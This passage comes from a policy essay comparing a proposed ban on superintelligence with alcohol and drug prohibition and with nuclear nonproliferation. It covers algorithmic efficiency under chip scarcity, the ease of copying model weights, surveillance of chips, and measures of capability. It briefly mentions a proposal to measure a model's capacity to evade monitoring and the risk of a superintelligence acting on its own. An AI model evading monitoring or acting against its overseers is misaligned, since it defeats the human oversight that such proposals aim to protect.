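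Buying cooperation might also cost more than it did with CFCs. The CFC fund started with $240 million, including the money for India and China, and paid countries to adopt substitutes that often worked as well. A government that believed superintelligence would make its country the richest or strongest in the world would want far more in return for giving it up.

This pressure depends on the largest powers agreeing first. The United States and Europe could threaten South Korea's electronics exports because they had already accepted limits on their own CFC industries. Scher and colleagues concede that an AI agreement needs both the United States and China, and that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to halt development. Miotti also acknowledges that Washington has little appetite for international cooperation, but replies that people once said the same about nuclear non-proliferation,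 and that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. However, several more countries have built nuclear weapons since then, so that record shows restraint only in their use.

ControlAI proposes an agreement that takes effect only when enough countries have joined. As long as those countries had to include the main rivals, this would remove the fear of giving up AI while a rival carries on. It would not persuade a government that wanted superintelligence for itself, and if the United States or China refused to sign, the agreement would bind nobody.

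An agreement between the United States and China would not cover other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that without global enforcement, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. However, American and Chinese companies would then have an interest in keeping chips from outsiders, because they would not want competitors to profit from rules that they themselves had to obey. American and European manufacturers had the same interest in keeping out foreign refrigerators.

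## Would a ban push hidden developers toward smaller and more efficient systems?

Inspections and export controls can limit how many chips a hidden developer has, but not how efficiently it uses them. If owning a large cluster is dangerous, methods that need fewer chips become more valuable. Some opponents of a ban therefore expect it to speed up the search for such methods. They borrow this reasoning from the "iron law of prohibition" in drug policy, the claim that stricter enforcement makes banned goods more concentrated because concentrated goods are easier to hide and move.

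### Why smugglers prefer spirits to beer

Richard Cowan, who later led a group that campaigns to legalise marijuana, coined the phrase "iron law of prohibition" in a 1986 article about crack cocaine. "The more intense the law enforcement, the more potent the drugs will become," he wrote, as quoted in Undark's *How Iron-Clad Is the Iron Law of Prohibition?* (2023). According to Filter's *Infographic*, he reasoned that buyers and sellers both want contraband to take up little space. He also pointed out that synthetic substitutes for heroin already existed, some a thousand times as strong.

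The economic basis for this is the Alchian-Allen theorem, under which adding the same fixed cost to a cheap product and an expensive one makes the expensive one a better bargain by comparison. Mises Wire's *Why the Drug War Makes Drugs More Potent* applies the theorem to drugs.

Suppose a litre of beer contains 50 ml of alcohol and costs $1, while a litre of spirits contains 400 ml and costs $8, so the alcohol costs 2 cents a millilitre in both. A ban then adds $8 to the price of a litre of either drink, to cover the risk of carrying it. Beer now costs $9 a litre, or 18 cents per millilitre of alcohol, and spirits cost $16 a litre, or 4 cents per millilitre of alcohol. Alcohol in beer has become 4.5 times as expensive as alcohol in spirits.

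This works only if the risk depends on volume. If the ban's only effect were that police seized a quarter of all shipments, the prices of both drinks would rise by a third and neither would gain an advantage. The pressure also weakens as a product gets stronger. In the example, doubling the strength of beer saves 8 cents per millilitre of alcohol, while doubling the strength of spirits saves only 1 cent.

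### How well the iron law fits the evidence

Alcohol prohibition fits the theory best. In figures that the Cato Institute reproduces, beer prices rose much more than spirits prices under Prohibition. According to another Cato Institute article, spirits and fortified wines went from 40% of alcohol consumption to almost 90%, and people quickly returned to beer and wine after Repeal. That return is hard to explain if tastes had simply changed. Homemade beer also survived, as the theory would predict, because people didn't have to smuggle it.

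These estimates are rough, and the Cato Institute opposes drug prohibition. *What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition* sets out to correct a standard account of Prohibition that includes the switch to spirits.

Cannabis is a much weaker example, because it has become more potent with and without a ban. *Trends in Illicit Cannabis Potency* (Vernich, Stefani and colleagues, 2023) reports that the concentration of THC, the main intoxicating ingredient, in illegal hashish seized around Rome rose from 13.7% in 2015 to 27.1% in 2022. But in the United States, cannabis seized between 1990 and 2010 was more potent in states that had legalised medical use (9.1% THC) than in other states (5.6%), according to *Implications of Medical and Recreational Marijuana Laws for Neuroscience Research*.

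Canada legalised recreational cannabis in 2018. *Comparative analysis of metals, pesticides, mycotoxins, microbial contaminants and THC potency* (Fiering, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that 27 of 50 illegal samples contained less than 175 milligrams of THC per gram, while only two of 50 legal products were labelled below that level. The true difference is smaller, because nearly half the legal products contained less than 80% of the THC stated on their labels. Even so, there is no sign that the illegal cannabis was stronger.

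Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid 50 to 100 times as strong as heroin, is the most disputed case. In 2017 the public health researchers Leo Beletsky and Corey Davis argued that enforcement had pushed Americans from prescription painkillers to heroin and then to fentanyl. Undark reports one researcher's estimate that all the illicit fentanyl entering the United States in 2016 would have fitted into ten industrial barrels. Users didn't generally ask for the change, and most of those interviewed for *As safe as possible*, a study of people who use illegal opioids, preferred the older heroin.

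Fentanyl also has advantages that have little to do with its compactness. It needs no poppy fields, so people can make it more cheaply and almost anywhere. A RAND report described in Reason's *How Innovative Responses to Prohibition Set Off a Deadly Fentanyl Explosion* stresses new ways to synthesise it, cheap international shipping and online sales. Jonathan Caulkins, a drug policy researcher, told Undark that much of the fentanyl arriving from Mexico came in pills that were less than 2% fentanyl. He argued that traffickers who cared so much about bulk would press the pills after crossing the border.

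More recently, tighter control seems to have made fentanyl weaker. American deaths from synthetic opioids peaked at 76,000 in 2023, and the annual rate fell by more than a third by the end of 2024. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, which Caulkins co-wrote, suggests that a major disruption to supply was responsible, possibly caused by Chinese government action. Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the disruption reduced the drug's potency as well as its availability. Restrictions on precursor chemicals were the most likely cause, according to *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop*, an announcement from CISSM, a University of Maryland research centre. The announcement adds that the decline had already lasted longer than many experts would have expected.

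Traffickers have a reason to concentrate a drug when it is plentiful but risky to move, but they dilute it when they can't get enough of the active ingredient. Methamphetamine, for example, became much less pure when the US government closed two chemical suppliers in 1995. A ban on AI would make large clusters risky and chips scarce, so a hidden developer might find a more efficient method or simply build a weaker model.

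### What small groups would have to achieve

In the AI version of the iron law, small groups would start from models that companies have already released and improve them with little equipment. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers can also improve a model's answers without retraining it by letting it work longer on each problem.

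Training a new model is much harder. The sixteen H100s that the treaty draft would leave unmonitored would need about 1,700 years to repeat Grok 4's training run. Doing it in one year would require a 1,700-fold improvement in efficiency. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, that improvement would take just under seven years. Barnett cites estimates of yearly improvement from threefold to sixtyfold, and at sixtyfold it would take less than two years.

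Those rates come from a legal, well-funded industry that publishes some of its research. The iron law matters here only if a ban would raise them, or at least not lower them much. Bootleggers already knew how to distil spirits, but hidden AI developers would have to discover better methods, and illegality hampers research in ways it doesn't hamper distilling.

### Would hidden developers improve faster?

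Legal developers already have a strong incentive to use fewer chips. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a 2023 proposal for a moratorium, acknowledged that existing incentives were driving efficiency gains that could undermine a compute limit. At the treaty draft's price of about $31,000 a chip, a method that reduced OpenAI's chip needs by 10% would free 170,000 H100-equivalents, worth more than $5 billion. The same reduction would save a hidden developer with 10,000 chips about $31 million, or $310 million if secrecy made every chip ten times as expensive.

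But a legal company can choose between better methods and more chips, while a hidden developer may be limited to better methods. The two might therefore look for different methods. Legal companies want ones that work well in huge training runs, and those don't always help in small runs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period and could account for less than a tenfold gain. From published research, they estimated that other innovations added less than another tenfold, so the total gain for small training runs was under a hundredfold.

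Most of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with scale, above all the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an older design to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They conclude that progress has helped developers with large amounts of compute more than those with little.

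A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year. At that pace, the 1,700-fold improvement would take about 18 years instead of seven. However, sixteen H100s running for a year would perform far more operations than these experiments used, so the improvement would probably take between seven and 18 years. The estimates for large models are extrapolations, since none of the models tested had more than 30 million weights.

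The best argument for the AI version of the iron law is that past research may have favoured large training runs because everyone expected compute to keep growing, a possibility raised in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Developers had no incentive to look for methods suited to permanent scarcity, so we can't conclude that few exist just because few have been found. A long ban would create that incentive. Nobody has tested this, and it is hard to see how anyone could without withholding chips from a large research community for years.

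Discovering even a small-scale method takes compute, though perhaps not much. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models. Scher notes that about half needed only a few chips, and about half needed no more operations than training GPT-2 took. The inventors of the transformer ran their published experiments on one machine with less than a tenth of the computing power of a single H100. The experiments used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, 1/250 of the level at which the treaty draft would require approval.

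Barnett concludes that limits on compute are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically by themselves. But he counted only the experiments reported in the papers that introduced each innovation, leaving out failed attempts and later tests at larger scales, which may have used much more compute. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the amount used to develop each one has also been growing. If that trend continues, a typical innovation in this group would require about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Barnett acknowledges that researchers short of chips might run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner.

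A ban would also deprive hidden developers of colleagues, funding and published results. Moonshiners could work without new research, but AI researchers make progress largely by building on other people's work. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) predicts that cheaply trained models will eventually catch up with the frontier. It adds that smaller developers' progress could slow substantially if leading companies kept their innovations secret, though they would still catch up eventually if some shared progress continued. Small developers also improve their models by training them on larger models' answers. If a ban stopped companies from building larger models, this source of improvement would eventually run out.

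Scher guesses that the ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress is proportional to effort, the remaining researchers would then have to be 10 to 100 times as productive to keep up the old pace. Scarcity might well change what they worked on, but it is unlikely to make them that much more productive.

### DeepSeek and the chip controls

Chinese developers have worked under American chip controls since 2022, and DeepSeek became the standard example of scarcity producing efficiency. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, released in December 2024, says that the company trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips in about 2.8 million chip-hours, at a cost of roughly $5.6 million if each chip rented for $2 an hour. Grok 4, released the following year, took more than 80 times as many chip-hours.

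According to DeepSeek's report, the $5.6 million covers only the official training of V3, not earlier research and experiments. If final training made up a tenth of DeepSeek's computing costs, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, the total would have been closer to $56 million, still a small sum by the industry's standards.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek's V3 as evidence that better algorithms can bring a developer close to the frontier despite limited hardware. It argues that even the strictest controls would not be enough to stop progress. That may be true even if scarcity did not cause the progress, since DeepSeek might have made the same discoveries with more chips.

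Scarcity probably caused some of DeepSeek's efficiency gains. The H800 was a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified to comply with the 2022 export rule. It calculated just as fast but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek's engineers put a lot of work into reducing the resulting delays, which developers with unrestricted chips had less reason to do.

Most of the ideas in V3 came from elsewhere, however. Barnett catalogued 17 innovations in the model, of which DeepSeek had developed five. He thinks even that share may be too high, because developers tend to cite their own work. A chip shortage at DeepSeek can't explain the other twelve. OpenAI had more chips than almost anyone, yet its gpt-oss-120B model took only slightly more operations to train than DeepSeek-R1, which is based on V3. OpenAI may have learned from DeepSeek's published methods, but it evidently didn't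 need a shortage to use them.

Chinese developers have also kept looking for more chips, by smuggling them and renting them abroad. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which drew American officials' attention to the practice in 2026, came out more than a year and a half after V3. Chinese companies would have had little reason to go to this trouble if they had learned from scarcity to do without large amounts of compute.

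The Chinese experience is an imperfect guide to a ban. Some chips got past the controls, so Chinese developers faced less scarcity than a hidden developer would and had less reason to economise. But they could also hire openly, raise money, sell their products and read American research, which would be harder for a hidden developer. On balance, DeepSeek is good evidence that a capable team can do a lot with about 2,000 chips, but weak evidence that restricting chips speeds up research.

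### Restricting the research itself

Some advocates of a ban also want to stop efficiency research, as the treaty draft would, so that limits on chips keep working. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because governments can't make people forget a method the way they can confiscate chips.

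*Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes a similar case. It acknowledges that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms and that some might share results through an underground network. But it predicts that a ban on publishing would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, and that police and intelligence agencies would deal with the rest.

The 99.9% figure is a guess, and no drug law has come close to it. But the comparison with drugs may be too pessimistic, because far fewer people can do AI research. Even if there were 50,000 qualified researchers, 0.1% of them would be 50 people. The most determined would be the most likely to continue, and one of them might find something important. But they would have lost most of their colleagues and nearly all of their funding.

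Enforcement would be intrusive. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work, but this would fail if they moved to countries that refused to cooperate. Governments might also refuse to let foreigners inspect classified research programs, even ones unrelated to AI. Barnett wants the restrictions to cover only research that makes AI more capable in general, but that boundary would be hard to draw because a technique that makes a medical model cheaper to train may work just as well on a forbidden one. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that attempts to monitor or shape research on algorithms are rare, largely because of political and practical difficulties.

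The nuclear precedent is only partly helpful. Governments keep weapon designs and some enrichment methods secret but let physicists publish basic research on lasers, even though lasers can separate uranium isotopes. They can tolerate that research because anyone who used it to make a bomb would still need uranium. An AI developer with an efficient enough method might need only the kind of computers already in millions of homes.

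A ban on publication could also leave governments less informed about how quickly AI is becoming more efficient, because estimates of this rely heavily on published papers and models. If researchers stopped publishing, officials would have to decide how many chips a person could safely own without knowing how much a hidden group could do with them. Governments could find out by doing the research themselves, but each would then have to convince the others that its laboratory existed only to enforce the ban.

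## Where do both comparisons fail?

A bootlegger who sells a bottle of whisky has to make another for the next customer, and a batch of weapons-grade uranium can be used in a bomb only once. Someone who gives away a copy of an AI model still has the original, and everyone who receives a copy can pass it on.

### Copying a model costs almost nothing

Nuclear inspectors can detect a diversion because the diverted uranium is missing from the inventory. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals with the company, so no inventory would reveal the theft.

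Copying also makes it less useful to destroy most of the supply. If police destroy 99.9% of a country's illegal whisky, drinkers have to share the remaining 0.1%. But if 1,000 people hold a forbidden model and each independently has a 99.9% chance of deleting it, there is still a 63% chance that at least one copy survives, and it could be copied again for everyone else. With 10,000 holders, a surviving copy is almost certain.

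Bomb designs are of little use without uranium, so nuclear rules could develop piecemeal over decades, usually in response to crises. Sastry and colleagues argue that with AI, governments would instead need controls and strong protection against theft before capable models became widely available.

The time available is short, because "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the weights, are only months behind the best private models, whose developers sell access but don't release the weights. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best private models on public sale. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI put the average gap for the year so far at four months, up from its earlier estimate of three. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are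 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months.

Raschka acknowledges that companies may reach each level of capability privately some time before they sell it. But if a model already on sale turned out to be dangerous, governments might have only a few months before somebody published an equally capable one. In the summer of 2026 Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026).

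This is a much bigger problem for a ban on possessing models than for a ban on training them. No government could expect to recover files that are already on thousands of hard drives. But a better open-weight model also needs a large training run, so a ban that stopped such runs would leave the public with nothing more capable than the models already published. Governments would also have to protect any stronger models that companies had trained but not published, because a single leak would be irreversible.

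Because models are cheap to copy, a developer who sold them illegally would struggle to recover the cost of training. Drug dealers' customers come back because they use up what they buy, but someone who buys a copy of a secret model never needs another and can resell it to the developer's other customers. The developer could keep the model and sell its answers instead, but that would require computers that ran constantly and a way for customers to reach them, both of which would make the developer easier to find.

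### Watching chips may mean watching their users

Villasenor objected in 2023 that computing power, unlike uranium, has endless lawful uses. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay by thedavidsj that also appeared on the forum LessWrong, takes this objection further. Uranium in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Electricity is useful for almost everything, but governments can make sure that uranium goes only into power stations without knowing what anyone does with the power. AI chips are themselves general-purpose, so somebody has to look at what a chip's user is doing to learn whether the chip is training a forbidden model or simulating a bridge.

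In the essay, thedavidsj reports having played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, and having spent months looking for a way to detect only the dangerous computations while preserving everyone else's privacy. thedavidsj concluded that there probably isn't one. The essay accepts some export controls and identity checks on buyers, but opposes control over the whole world's supply of computing power because it would make whoever ran it enormously powerful and might produce a permanent authoritarian society.

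Defenders of a ban sometimes reply that the nuclear comparison is about governments, not computer users. A leader who built superintelligence in breach of a treaty would risk sanctions or war, as a leader who builds a nuclear bomb does now. That may explain how the treaty would deter governments, but each government would still have to police the chips in its own country, so the worry about surveillance remains.

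The blogger Scott Alexander addresses that worry in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 defence of *Plan A*. Under that plan, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Data centres that trained AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and would have to prove they were running the code they claimed to run. Eventually, either the United States or China could halt the chips remotely.

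Alexander compares this with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. The factories and pharmacies that handle Xanax also have to register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply costs $14, and the rules have not turned the country into a police state. He expects chips to be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them. He thinks the main burden would be paperwork, which would move the chip industry from about average to the most heavily regulated 5% of industries.

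Xanax is a better comparison than cocaine for a plan that would supervise a lawful product. But the Xanax comparison also supports part of thedavidsj's argument. As Alexander mentions, pharmacies must record each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The system tracks individual patients because much of the danger lies in what they do with the pills. The equivalent for chips would be a record of what each customer of a data centre was computing.

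How many people that would affect depends on where governments set the threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe isn't training a model, and inspectors would have little reason to read the conversation. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from any controls. But in 2024 they thought international monitoring of how chips were being used would probably be unacceptably intrusive with the techniques then available. The treaty draft's cap of 16 H100-equivalents would affect university laboratories and small firms as well as the big companies.

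Home computers are a more distant concern. Astral Codex Ten cites *Plan A*'s estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, linked together. The largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips rather than home devices. But if efficiency kept tripling each year, then after three years, matching today's frontier model would take only 0.2–0.4% of the world's phones and computers.

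*Plan A* has a fallback if production of consumer devices heads toward twice its current level, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at present growth rates. Governments would limit and tax the devices, or require manufacturers to redesign the chips so that the chips couldn't train AI. Completely preventing this could be difficult, because graphics and AI both depend on multiplying large grids of numbers, but manufacturers could more easily make the chips inefficient at AI.

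Alexander and thedavidsj could therefore both be right at different times. As long as frontier training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, governments can inspect data centres and leave almost everyone else alone. If training someday needed no more hardware than a small business owns, governments would have to inspect small businesses or accept that the ban no longer worked.

They also disagree about what would happen without controls. Alexander expects an unregulated race to leave one company, perhaps together with its government, with most of the power. *Plan A* aims for about ten companies in three to six countries by 2035, each with at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. But Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the controls and leave out the measures meant to spread power.

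### One success could be enough

A law that halves drinking can prevent much of the harm from alcohol, but a ban that stops most AI projects might not be enough if a single superintelligence could be catastrophic.

Suppose that 100 projects would try to build superintelligence, that a ban stops 95 of them, and that each remaining project's chance of success is independent of the others. These are invented numbers, but they show how much depends on the odds facing each project:

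| Chance that each project succeeds | Chance of at least one success without a ban | Chance of at least one success with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 5% |
| 10% | Almost 100% | 41% |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 97% |

An alcohol law that stopped 95% of drinking would be a great success, but an AI ban that stopped 95% of projects would work about as well only if the remaining 5% were unlikely to succeed. Those projects' chances of success would not be independent, since if nobody can build superintelligence with 10,000 chips, every project of that size will fail. Limits on chips can therefore help both by reducing the number of projects and by making the remaining ones less likely to succeed.

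The nuclear record falls short by this standard too. Four countries besides the five recognised nuclear powers now have the bomb. The world has survived this partly because nuclear states can deter one another, and because a bomb does nothing until somebody uses it. Sastry and colleagues add that there has been no nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years. But a superintelligence that acted on its own could do harm without any government deciding to use it, so even four failures in half a century might be too many.

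The same danger could justify much more expensive and intrusive enforcement than governments have ever used against drugs. This worries thedavidsj because such enforcement could lead to a permanent dictatorship, which would also need to arise only once. In the essay, thedavidsj concludes that heavy controls on computing probably create more risk than they prevent, but does not estimate either risk. Decades of nuclear inspections have not led to such a dictatorship, although they have never had to cover equipment with as many everyday uses as computing hardware.

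Some harm from AI does accumulate, as harm from drugs does. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A rule that stops most offenders is well worth having against this kind of misuse. It would be a mistake to demand perfect enforcement of every AI rule just because one danger might require it.

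### No agreed test identifies a superintelligence

Both comparisons fail partly because nobody has an agreed test for superintelligence. By contrast, a laboratory can identify heroin in a powder or measure the share of uranium-235 in a sample, and Prohibition agents could test whether a drink contained more than 0.5% alcohol.

Any such test might also come too late, because a system has to exist before anyone can examine it. Uranium's enrichment level gives some warning of how close its owner is to a bomb, but nobody can say how close today's models are to superintelligence.

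Most proposals therefore limit something easier to count, usually the number of operations in a training run. Epoch AI also publishes a capabilities index that combines the results of many tests into one score. Its figures show how loosely the two are related:

| Model | Released | Estimated training operations | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
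| gpt-oss-120B | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

The Sanders–Casar bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover GPT-4 but not gpt-oss-120B, which used less than a quarter as many operations and scores 15 points higher. For scale, Epoch AI puts the difference between GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5 at about eight points. The bill's separate list of precursor traits might still cover gpt-oss-120B. Kimi K2.5 roughly matched Grok 4's score with about 1/86 of the operations, though the estimate of Grok 4's operations is speculative and the two scores' margins of error overlap.

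The treaty draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ avoids this problem for now because all five models exceed it. But it would prevent companies from training replacements for models that people already use every day. A threshold high enough to allow those models could also allow more capable ones a few years later.

Even the leading companies' newest models can take less computing to train than outsiders expect. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many took far fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations the year before.

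In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's own leaders call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had proposed that companies base such limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training.

Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the idea but described three drawbacks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and software rewards good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss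 would have stopped the weaker model first.

The other two drawbacks concern how companies would respond, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. They could change their training methods to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. They might also rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour.

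Kaplan also proposes tracking a finished model's overall ability, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is close to what supporters of a ban fear most. But inspectors could not measure it by testing a model, because it depends on the work of an entire laboratory.

Drug regulators have a milder version of this problem. Methamphetamine makers could switch ingredients to get around the rules, but chemists could still recognise the drug when the police seized it. Under an AI treaty, two governments could honestly disagree about whether a system was illegal, and no laboratory test would settle the dispute.

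### Most users could keep what they have

Many Americans in 1920 wanted the alcohol that Prohibition had just banned. But a superintelligence ban could let people keep using the AI models they already have, as if Prohibition had banned spirits and allowed beer.

The models already published would meet much of the ordinary demand for AI, so those users would not need a black market in superintelligence. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and other tasks that made Anthropic's business grow. Mozilla reports that farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal, and that a New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for the Māori language.

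This advantage depends on how governments write the law. Astral Codex Ten explains that *Plan A* would stop companies in the United States and China from training new open-weight models after 2030 but would not involve searching for old ones. By contrast, the possession clause in the Sanders–Casar bill could make people offenders merely for keeping a model they already used.

People might not stay satisfied with existing models, either. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work when it appeared in January 2025. A ban then would have left people with much less useful open-weight models than they had by August 2026. But unlike drinkers in 1920, they would not have known what they were missing.

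Existing models are a poor substitute for more advanced AI for anyone who wants to stay ahead of a rival. A drinker can enjoy a beer even if the neighbours have whisky, but a government that suspects another of building superintelligence will find little reassurance in having existing models. Keeping those models legal would therefore reduce demand for banned AI most among ordinary users, who could never have built a superintelligence anyway, and least among governments, which might be able to build one.

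### What an imperfect comparison can teach

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics often dismiss such lessons because AI is software with many uses, private companies lead its development, and people disagree about its dangers. The review's main finding is that scholars use the comparison in several ways that don't require the two technologies to be closely alike.

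Writers on AI can borrow nuclear strategists' well-developed theories of deterrence and stability to describe where AI differs. One proposal adapts mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals don't seek dominance through superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's AI facilities.

Early efforts to control nuclear technology also failed in ways that could recur with AI. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and concluded that an AI project with equally strict security would still leak its key ideas, leaving rivals close behind. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it. On one account that Hatz cites, Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve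 American dominance. China could see the same motive in an AI treaty that froze the present distribution of chips.

That plan failed, but governments had taken it seriously. Hatz argues that such precedents widen the range of policies people are willing to consider. Between 1944 and 1951, officials discussed giving up national control of nuclear technology, an idea that would have seemed naive a few years earlier. A frightening AI accident might make similarly ambitious proposals politically possible for a while, although the nuclear discussions ended without an agreement.

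Hatz argues that discovering why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. Scholars who examined proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that inspectors would struggle to monitor software that changes quickly and is easy to copy. Several of them focused on chips instead, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Material accounting would likewise fail for model weights but could work for chips.

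The review does not show that these lessons are correct. Hatz included only works that engaged closely with nuclear history and made recommendations for AI, so her sample is largely work by people who found the comparison worth making. She also repeats a warning that nuclear history happened only once. Nobody can rerun it without Hiroshima or the Cold War to see which conditions made controls possible.

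Drug policy offers many more cases than uranium enrichment does, including the 37 precursor controls that Giommoni and colleagues reviewed. Frontier training resembles enrichment more than it resembles the drug trade, but there is much better evidence on how illegal drug suppliers respond to enforcement. A government trying to predict how chip smugglers would react to a new rule would probably learn more from past controls on cold medicines containing drug precursors than from the history of nuclear weapons.
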